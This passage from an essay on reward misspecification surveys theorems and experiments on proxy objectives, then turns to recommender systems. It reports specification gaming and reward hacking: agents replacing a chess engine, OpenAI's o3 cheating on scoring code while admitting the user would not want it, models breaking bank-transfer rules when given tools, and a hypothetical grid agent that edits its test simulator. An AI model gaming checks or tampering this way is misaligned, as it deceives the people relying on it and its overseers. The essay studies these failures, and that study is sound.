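These results don't show how large the harm is. In the example with E, the loss from the hackable move is 0.05. The paper describes its definition as arguably too strict, partly because it treats both directions of disagreement alike. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would undervalue one.

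*Correlated Proxies* uses a looser test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. When the proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, hacking occurs only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is to do nothing, picking B fails the test and picking E passes it. This test bears much more directly on damage, but it doesn't show how large the damage can get.

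### When one omission costs everything

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models proxy objectives that omit some of what a person values. The person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

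If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still lower it a little to raise an attribute that the proxy rewards, so the state would not be final.

Whether this is a disaster depends mostly on the floor. Suppose a company cares about revenue $x$ and its customers' well-being $y$, with $x + y \le 10$ and utility

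$$U = (1 - e^{-x}) + (1 - e^{-y}).$$

Utility is highest, at about 2, when $x = y = 5$. A robot told to maximise revenue pushes well-being to its minimum. If that minimum is 0, utility falls to about 1, which is disappointing but tolerable. If it is −3, utility is about −18, and if it is −10, utility is about −22,000.

The main theorem in the paper has two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe this as a world in which moving too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Second, the lower bound on at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be low enough. Under these conditions, a robot that optimises any fixed incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below the chosen level, whatever optimisation method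 it uses.

The compactness condition does real work. If utility in the example were simply $x + y$, the robot could trade well-being for revenue forever and utility would stay at 10. What makes the exponential version dangerous is diminishing returns: each extra unit of revenue is worth less, while each lost unit of well-being hurts more. The authors prove that compactness follows when three things hold:

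- the value of an attribute relative to its resource cost never rises as the attribute increases, and tends to zero;
- utility and resource costs are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- every extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

Skalse and colleagues describe the result's dependence on diminishing returns and rising costs as a limitation. It's a fairly mild one, since people value a tenth coat or meal much less than the first. The floor matters more for general and narrow systems. The original chess engine cannot lower its owner's savings, so the floor for savings is the current balance. Connecting the engine to the £5,000 betting account lowers that floor by £5,000 plus any credit, and giving it a command line lowers the floors for many other things that the piece count omits.

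The paper's example is a mild case. A system ranks online content, and its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that optimizes only two of them ends up with a total of about 14.

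Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the model can prevent the decline. In one, the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, so any increase in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal increase in true utility. This is roughly a formal version of domain restriction, and they accept that it's hard to achieve when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

The other change lets the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot may waste resources, because the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can reward the attributes that currently matter most, get a guaranteed improvement as long as the world changes only slightly, then revise the proxy and repeat. This requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for the person to respond, and not to interfere with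 the revisions. Wiener's bottle factory would fail the speed requirement, because its owner learns about the unsold bottles six months late.

### How much must a designer tell the agent?

A low floor makes catastrophe possible in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but perhaps a designer could avoid it by describing more of what people value. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to work out how much description that would take. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them. With such an objective, a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it. A reward for imitating people's actions could teach the agent only what people already do.

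In this model, the designer fixes the proxy $\hat{r}$ before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about it and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. A catastrophe is defined by comparing two kinds of ignorance.

- The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would just fall over, which is useless but benign.
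- The primordial value $\bar{V}$ is the best expected true reward from competently maximising a reward function chosen without that information. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary formula.

A catastrophe is performance below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between the two. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its proxy measures the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. A less capable agent would struggle to get its code accepted.

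Their main theorem gives the information that a proxy must contain if the agent's expected true reward is to reach the threshold:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\right).$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward $r^*$ and the proxy, in bits. A designer who sends a fixed-length message, in the form of code, written rules or human ratings, must send at least that many bits. On the right, $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two biased coins are. One lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$, where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of true reward when the agent maximises that uninformed reward function. This factor is large when optimising an arbitrary reward almost always goes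 badly.

The remaining factor depends on attainability, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$, which is the probability that a fully informed agent would succeed if it tried to bring about outcome $o$, averaged over the environments it might face. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the factor is a million.

The designer can't just name one good outcome, because it may turn out to be unattainable. Suppose all outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups and only one group is attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group, so the proxy is reasonably safe only if it gives a good outcome the highest score in most of the groups. If knowing the true rewards in one group doesn't help predict those in another, the designer needs about 1,000 times as much information as for a single group.

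With a threshold of 0.5 and $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2 = 0.01$, the coin factor is about 2.3 bits. An attainability of one in a million raises the minimum to 2.3 million bits. A person choosing between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million such choices. If a strong player can always force a win at some game, and the only outcomes are winning, drawing and losing, attainability is 1 and the minimum is again 2.3 bits. This fits the idea that objectives are easier to specify in narrow domains, although 2.3 bits is only a minimum and may not be enough.

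The paper's figures are far larger. It estimates that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, since an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. This probably overstates the requirement. The formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and if one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, however long its full description is. Most conceivable records are random noise that no working grid would produce, so safe ones could be rare enough to make the estimate reasonable. But a designer could exclude most of that noise with a short rule, if a single rule could cover many outcomes.

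### Do outcomes have anything in common?

The theorem doesn't allow such a rule. It assumes that true rewards are independent and identically distributed across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Under this assumption, people's values are an enormous list of unrelated numbers, so it's not very surprising that they take a long time to communicate.

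Real preferences have much more structure. For example, the sentence "Keep the hospitals supplied with electricity" helps to sort a huge number of possible futures. An agent that already understands the sentence needs only a short message from its designer, as Barnett's argument about GPT-4 would suggest. But in the model, anything the proxy reflects about human preferences has to come through the designer's message, so for a proxy built from a language model, that message would include the training text, which is very long.

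Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, which divides the outcomes into cells. The true reward is the same throughout each cell and independent between cells. The formula stays the same except that it uses the attainability of a cell, the highest probability with which the agent can reach any outcome inside it. They argue that this changes little, because a cell is exactly as hard to reach as a single outcome if the environment is deterministic and either all or none of the outcomes in a cell are attainable.

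The second condition is hard to accept for large cells. One cell might contain every record in which the grid works well, including records of both a calm week and a stormy one. If the week is stormy, the agent can reach only some of these. Suppose a cell holds a million outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and the factor of a million shrinks to about 1.6.

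Smaller cells make it more believable that all the outcomes in a cell are equally attainable. But neighbouring small cells contain very similar outcomes, so it's hard to believe that their true rewards are independent. The theorem needs both properties, and in realistic cases making one more plausible seems to make the other less so.

A further assumption is that what people want is independent of what is attainable. This also looks doubtful, because people have spent centuries arranging the world to suit themselves, and futures that resemble the present tend to be both attainable and fairly good. The proof also explicitly assumes an environment in which random behaviour is safe.

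The paper seems to have drawn no published criticism yet. It proves that a fixed objective for a very capable agent can need an impractical amount of information if people's values have little structure that the agent can use. Whether human values are like that remains an open question. The theorem covers only objectives that designers fix in advance, and the paper suggests continued learning from people as a possible way to avoid the problem.

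### A little optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can send, optimising some proxy by some positive amount does better on average than the best uninformed policy. The only substantial condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes.

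The agent begins with $P_0$, an equal mixture of the best uninformed policies. It then looks for a mixture with a higher proxy reward and pays a penalty for moving away from $P_0$. The result is

$$\hat{P}_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat{f}(\pi)},$$

where $\hat{f}(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$, and $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent stays with $P_0$. The authors use a proxy made from a faint copy of the true reward plus independent noise, and show that expected true reward initially rises as $\lambda$ increases from zero.

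We can try the same formula on the earlier actions. In a starting mixture chosen for illustration, the agent does nothing or chooses A, (3, 2), with almost equal probability, and chooses the disastrous C, (10, −1,000), one time in a million.

| Optimisation pressure $\lambda$ | Probability of C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0005% | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.01% | 1.6 |
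| 1 | 0.2% | −0.2 |
| 2 | 71% | −705 |

Moderate pressure mostly moves the agent from doing nothing to A, which is an improvement. Stronger pressure finds C.

The theorem doesn't show how to choose the right optimisation pressure in advance. Maier and colleagues summarise recent mathematical work showing that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal takes extreme values. If extreme gaps are rarer than extreme values of the goal, more optimisation stays useful. If they are more common, it can become useless or harmful, and in some cases the average true value falls without limit. A finite bound on harm rules out an unlimited fall, which would require arbitrarily bad outcomes.

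Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They also argue that people can't locate the breaking point in advance, because they can't write down the true goal and measure how far the AI's objective is from it. The mathematical results cover only particular families of probability distributions, so the claim that harm is a plausible default is more a judgement than a theorem.

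Developers might instead increase the pressure gradually and stop when true performance drops. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support by claiming that, under very general conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. The claim must need some restriction on how true reward varies with the proxy, because it fails if the example gains a fourth action with a proxy score of 20, a true value of 5 and a starting probability of one in a trillion. The average true value then rises at first, drops to about −53 at $\lambda = 1.5$, and recovers to about 2.9 at $\lambda = 2$. Gradual testing also allows some harm before anyone notices the drop, so it is a poor plan when C is bankruptcy.

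Marklund and colleagues describe their positive result as constraining the agent's capabilities. In the theorem, the agent keeps every policy and outcome it had before, but its behaviour must stay close to that of an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes. The researchers compare this with two common training practices, keeping a language model close to its pretrained version and stopping training early. The comparison is loose, since a pretrained language model already knows a great deal about its environment and its designer's wishes.

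In the terms used for the chess engine, this works like a competence limit. C is available at every value of $\lambda$ in the table, so the bound stays at 1,000 even where the agent rarely chooses C. Removing C would reduce the bound to zero, and the agent could not then leave the owner worse off than by doing nothing, however strongly it optimised.

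## What happens in experiments when an agent is given more options?

The theorems show that extra options can remove a guarantee that harm will stay small, but a trained agent may well put those options to good use. Experiments are better evidence of what it will do with them, though few experiments change only the agent's options.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt ran an early systematic study in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions and adjusts to earn more reward. Their agents drove cars in a traffic simulator, set social distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and played the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulator, the researchers wrote a true reward and at least one faulty proxy.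 They trained each agent only on a proxy, then scored it on the true reward.

The experiments mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. With five of the nine proxies, they also earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Suddenly? |
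|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises illness too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
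| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

One of the sudden drops involved cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged. Suppose nine cars are travelling at 30 metres per second while a tenth waits to join. If it joins and everyone slows to 25, the average speed is 25. If it stays where it is, the average is 27, including its speed of zero. Staying put therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the tenth car never completes its journey.

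Sudden changes like this give designers little warning. The researchers tried to spot bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already checked. Each detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

The four proxies marked "No" aren't necessarily safe either. When the researchers trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, the agent's true reward rose at first and then fell. Some of the agents that lost points for shooting found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

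Whether some of these results count as failures depends on whose preferences define the true reward. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. The researchers assumed a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment, and priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger agents used enough insulin to cost more overall, but many patients would happily pay the difference for the lower risk.

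The epidemic agent is more useful for thinking about domain restriction because it had only three actions. On each simulated day it could raise, lower or keep the current level of social distancing, out of five levels. Shannon's chess machine, by comparison, had 20 possible opening moves. When the proxy left out political cost, the larger agent tightened the rules early, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the researchers judged that it could cause public unrest. Whether or not they were right, a small action space doesn't prevent misalignment, nor does it keep the harm small if each action affects a whole city.

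Only one of the tests changed the agent's options directly. In the traffic simulator, the agent chooses an acceleration for each car it controls. The researchers rounded this number to the nearest multiple of a step size. For example, 0.7 becomes 1 with a step of 1, and 0.5 with a step of 0.5. Halving the step adds accelerations and keeps all the old ones. As the steps became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

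The extra options didn't raise the agent's proxy score much. They seem to have led it to a different way of earning the same score, one that was worse for the drivers. They probably didn't change the harm bound much, because a car with coarse controls can still stop and block a slip road. Finer controls mostly seem to have changed which of the possible outcomes the agent brought about.

This is decent evidence that more options can make a misspecified agent behave worse, but it comes from one simulator and one network size. Finer control also makes an agent more skilful, which is why the researchers count it as a form of capability, so the test can't separate the effect of having more options from the effect of greater skill. The agent also only drove cars, so the test can't show what happens when a system becomes competent in many domains.

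### Limits that nobody had built

A simulator's designers know roughly which actions they have allowed, but they can be wrong about what those actions affect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which machine-learning systems surprised the people who built them. Several broke limits their designers had taken for granted.

Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls, blocks and ramps. In early versions the playground had no edge, so the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then found they could force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at a certain angle, which kept the seekers from using it.

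Another group trained agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents' rewards went up during training because they had learned to run out of the zone in which the training software controlled them. Once they left it, the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle fairly well. The researchers had to change the software so that the built-in AI could no longer take control.

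Physical equipment allows even more surprises of this kind. Bird and Layzell used a search process modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. They deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm. The search found a circuit with a near-perfect score, but it was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, too briefly to show that the signal wasn't steady. The researchers had thought of the environment as a board of switches and transistors, but it also included the computers nearby.

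In these cases the designers relied on limits that didn't exist. The chess engine's limit was real, though unwritten, but nobody had checked whether the playground had an edge or whether the circuit could pick up radio waves.

The stakes were higher in a nuclear fusion experiment than in hide-and-seek. Researchers trained an agent to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a reactor, and it impressed the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds. But it did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. No human engineer would have used them that way. The physicists asked the team not to do it again because they feared something would break. The team removed those coils from the agent's action space and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma.

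That fix deliberately restricted the agent's domain, and the researchers gave up little by using it. It worked because the experts could recognise the dangerous action on sight and the agent didn't need that action.

Cases like these can't show how often such failures happen, since people remember and retell the surprising ones. Most of the systems were also quite narrow. Dharna and colleagues claim that foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data, can "supercharge" the same failures. One of their examples comes from the dungeon game NetHack. Researchers rewarded an agent based on a language model's judgments of progress, then set it the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, much better than expected. It had learned to stay on the first level and eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which make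 other creatures change their appearance at random. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as done.

Earlier agents had never found this trick. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance led the agent to explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. That is plausible, but it's a guess about one experiment. Another case in the collection points partly the other way. An agent that had learned Minecraft from a huge set of videos of human play exploited a glitch that made an item appear without the agent crafting it. An agent trained only on the opening minutes of human play did not. The researchers thought this second agent better understood how people normally craft things. So knowledge of human behaviour can apparently help an agent find loopholes or keep it away from them, depending on what it learned.

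### Chess with and without a computer to hand

Language models that play chess allow a rough comparison with the engine that counts pieces. In the benchmark *LLM CHESS* (2025), a model's objective is to win, and it can only request the current board, request the legal moves, or make a move. One program checks the model's output and another enforces the rules, so the worst the model can do is lose. Many of the models struggled even against opponents that moved at random.

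In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) also asked language models to win at chess, but gave them wider access to the computer running the game. Some of the agents interfered with the software instead of trying to outplay their opponent. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in that experiment replacing the chess engine with a dummy program. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 among the models that behaved this way. Both are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before they answer.

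This resembles Omohundro's old example of a chess robot that increases its count of wins without playing. The goal was as ordinary as in a normal game. Interfering with the opponent required access to its software and enough knowledge of computers to use that access.

The two experiments aren't a controlled comparison, because they used different models and instructions. A model in *LLM CHESS* might have been willing to tamper with the game, but the interface made tampering impossible, so the benchmark can't measure that willingness. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026) also point out that the experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues covers only one toy setting.

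### How often do recent models cheat?

Later studies cover more tasks, and their rates of cheating vary widely. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, reports on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On a broad set of these tasks, o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs. On a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one of these research tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

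A possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring program on the research tasks. This would make the scoring easier to bypass, and might also have suggested doing so. But those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so the difference can't be attributed to access alone.

o3 often seemed to know that people wouldn't want this. After it had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably maintained that its actions were what the user wanted. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where the researchers tried it. When they presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts.

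These runs bear on Barnett's argument that a language model can supply the prohibitions its designers forgot. The model could state the prohibition when asked, but then violated it. METR considered the cheating fairly benign, mainly because o3 described what it was doing and its programs usually failed in obvious ways.

Agents can also cheat without touching any scoring program. Prasad and colleagues asked agents to build models that predict numbers from a table of data, and hid a shortcut in the table itself. In one task, each row belongs to a user or device, and the number to predict is

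$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is a list of 50 measurements and $\beta$ holds their weights, which a good model can learn. The offset $b_e$ is a fixed amount for user $e$, unrelated to the measurements. The same users appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can score very well by looking up each user's average. A hidden second test contains only new users, so the lookup doesn't help there.

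Across seven agents and three tasks of this kind, language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%, and the overall rate on the task with the user offsets was 82.5%. Half of the runs used a basic prompt that asked for the best public score, so an agent that used the lookup in those runs was arguably just following instructions. That excuse is much weaker in the other half, where the prompt warned against this kind of shortcut. The warning lowered the average rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from one model, GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the warning.

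In the runs that both judges called reward hacking, six of the seven agents nearly always showed that they had noticed the problem, for example by naming the shortcut. But an agent can notice a shortcut without recognising that it's unwanted, and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly described it as a successful strategy.

The results for Anthropic's Claude models show how much the rate of exploits depends on the test. Thaman found no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5 on standard file-processing and coding tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that two older Claude models had lower rates than any other developer's models. In the experiment with hidden shortcuts in the data, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of the seven agents. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight models on twenty tasks and found attempts to cheat on eighteen of them, but concluded from a baseline run of Claude Opus 4.8 that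 recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Some of these versions may be better behaved than others, but a low rate on one kind of loophole is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

All of this evidence concerns one task at a time. The nearest thing to evidence about breadth comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who built eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The agent games this setting if it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a sales agent that is short of its quota can reach it only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time.

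The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. All the models were trained on mathematics and coding problems, and some were trained on other tasks as well. Gaming rose about fourfold on average in the coding settings, but it also rose by 43% in the others. This suggests that a habit of exploiting loopholes can spread from one domain to another, which would be a real disadvantage of general systems compared with a chess engine, whose bad habits can't spread beyond chess. Part of the increase, however, occurred because some of the models were too weak before the training to game the harder settings at all.

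None of these studies compares a narrow system with a general one when both have the same faulty objective and the same access. That comparison would be hard to run, because a narrow system can't interpret most of what a general system has access to. For now, the claim that breadth itself adds danger rests much more on argument than on measurement.

### Changing the access but not the model

Researchers can separate the effect of access from that of competence by giving the same model more or fewer options. In the standard version of Thaman's tests, the workspace contained files the agent didn't need to read. In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. The honest method took about eight steps, but o3 finished in two by finding a file in the workspace that listed the answers and copying them. When Thaman removed that file, o3 did the task honestly.

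Across 13 models, a combination of less file access, stricter checking and similar changes reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed tasks about as often as before (82.8%, compared with 83.2%). Stricter checking improves the proxy objective, so it isn't purely a limit on access. Reducing file access alone cut exploits by 37%.

Models also appear to cheat more when the honest method takes more work, even if they have no new ways to cheat. When Thaman made the tasks harder but left the same shortcuts in place, the cheating rate rose for every model. It rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, although a change as small as the second could be chance.

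More options can also make an agent worse at its job. When *Proof-of-Use* (2025) added an irrelevant tool to a research agent that searches the web, the agent's performance dropped substantially. The agent tended to overuse the tools it had.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) made the cleanest attempt to change only a model's access to tools. They asked two openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules allowed at most $1,000 per transfer and prohibited splitting a larger sum into smaller transfers. Each model received the same requests and rules twice, once when it could only reply in text and once when it could make transfers.

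Without the transfer tool, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With it, the model broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests, and in 85% of requests that described the transfer vaguely, for example as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B followed the rules on every plain request but broke them or tried to in 76% of the vague ones. According to the paper's summary, both models complied perfectly in text, but in its results Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the rules up to 18% of the time for some kinds of request.

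The experiment holds competence fixed, since each model knew as much about banking in both versions. The comparison is less clean, because a model without the tool can't break the transfer limit, so the researchers had to compare what it wrote without the tool to what it did with it. The experiment also tested only two fairly weak models on a single task, which limits how far the results generalise.

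Yu and colleagues also ran a version in which the simulated bank blocked prohibited transfers. On requests that needed some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 still attempted a prohibited transfer 82% of the time. The block did not improve the model's behaviour, but it stopped all of those transfers.

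## Are recommender systems a counterexample?

The simulated bank could stop every prohibited transfer because a transfer was the only harmful thing the model could do there. Critics blame social media feeds for political hatred, ethnic violence and harm to children, although a feed looks even easier to contain because its software produces only an ordered list of posts. If the critics are even partly right, a system can do great damage with output about as narrow as a chess engine's.

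### How a platform ranks posts

The large platforms all rank posts in much the same way, as Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). When a user opens the app, the software first cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. On Facebook these have come mainly from friends and followed pages, while YouTube can draw on any video. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each candidate, mostly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. The software combines these predictions into one score per post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top, with some adjustments, for example to stop one person's posts from filling the screen.

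The score is a proxy objective. A platform wants users who keep coming back, but it has no good way to measure how much one post contributes to that, so it relies on actions it can record immediately. Narayanan's reconstruction of the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018 is roughly

$$S(u,i) = c \sum_k w_k\,P(k \mid u,i).$$

Here $P(k \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ responds to post $i$ with action $k$, such as a like. Engineers set the weight $w_k$ by hand, and $c$ adjusts for how close the user is to whoever posted.

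Internal documents give the weights for early 2018, according to Metz (2021), in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a "significant" comment 30, which meant little more than a comment at least five words long. Suppose the candidates for one user include a friend's photograph of a dog and an argument about immigration, with these invented probabilities:

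| Action | Points | Dog: chance | Dog: score | Argument: chance | Argument: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Total | | | 0.60 | | 1.50 |

The argument ranks first, even though the user is four times as likely to like the dog. But Facebook multiplied the points for interactions between strangers by 0.3. If that applied to the argument, its score would fall to 0.45 and the dog would rank first.

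A recommender system with 500 candidates can fill the first ten places in a feed in about $10^{27}$ ways, but each is a list of things other people wrote. It can't write a post, send a message or spend money, so its output is still limited.

A recommender system's competence is limited too. Narayanan describes software that finds patterns in behaviour and has no common sense, and on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts it recommends. But nothing limits the feed's environment. By 2021 Facebook had nearly three billion users, including the people who write the posts.

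### What Facebook's new weights rewarded

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company adopted this formula to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. The company also wanted to reverse a 2017 decline in comments, likes and reshares, according to documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

Staff produced the first version of the weights in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. However, a researcher pointed out to Metz that the document on the weights doesn't mention asking what the posts or comments contained. A comment congratulating a friend and a comment insulting a stranger's religion could both earn 30 points before the adjustment for closeness.

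The change worked by the company's main measures. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But many users surveyed in the summer of 2018 said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers later found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured.

Publishers and political parties had also noticed which posts the ranking promoted. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on their opponents but used what worked. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

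On Facebook, the ranking changed what people wrote, which changed the posts available for the next ranking. The software could therefore reach outcomes that no ordering of the old posts would have produced. Shannon's chess machine had no equivalent, because chess pieces don't change position in response to how a program scores them.

The documents are good evidence that Facebook's staff believed this was happening, but weaker evidence of how much the 2018 weights contributed. Publishers who complained had lost traffic (13% in BuzzFeed's case), and a party that runs a nasty campaign has an obvious reason to blame the algorithm. One research firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could easily explain the rise.

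Some of the incentive was also older. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that Facebook had been counting an emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2017 report that found highly political publishers were already especially good at angering their readers, and a 2019 report that found the new ranking had pushed up articles about abortion, religion and guns. Facebook's spokesman responded to the general accusation by saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is true but doesn't address whether the ranking made them worse.

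A feed could do harm in at least three ways. It could select harmful posts from those available, lead creators to produce more of them, or change what users want to see. The Facebook documents are mostly about the first two, while Russell's best-known argument about social media is about the third.

### Changing the user to suit the feed

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks can get them both by learning what people like and by changing people so that they are easier to predict. He says that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm pushes users towards the extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of what he describes as "a few lines of code".

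In the terms used for the chess engine, the user's mind is part of the environment, and the objective doesn't penalise altering it. Suppose somebody clicks on 5% of the posts in a balanced feed. If the first 1,000 posts are more extreme instead, the person clicks on only 30 rather than 50, but is left with stronger views and a click rate of 10% from then on. An algorithm that optimises only for the next click would never show the extreme posts. Over 10,000 posts, though, the balanced feed gets 500 clicks and the other gets 930.

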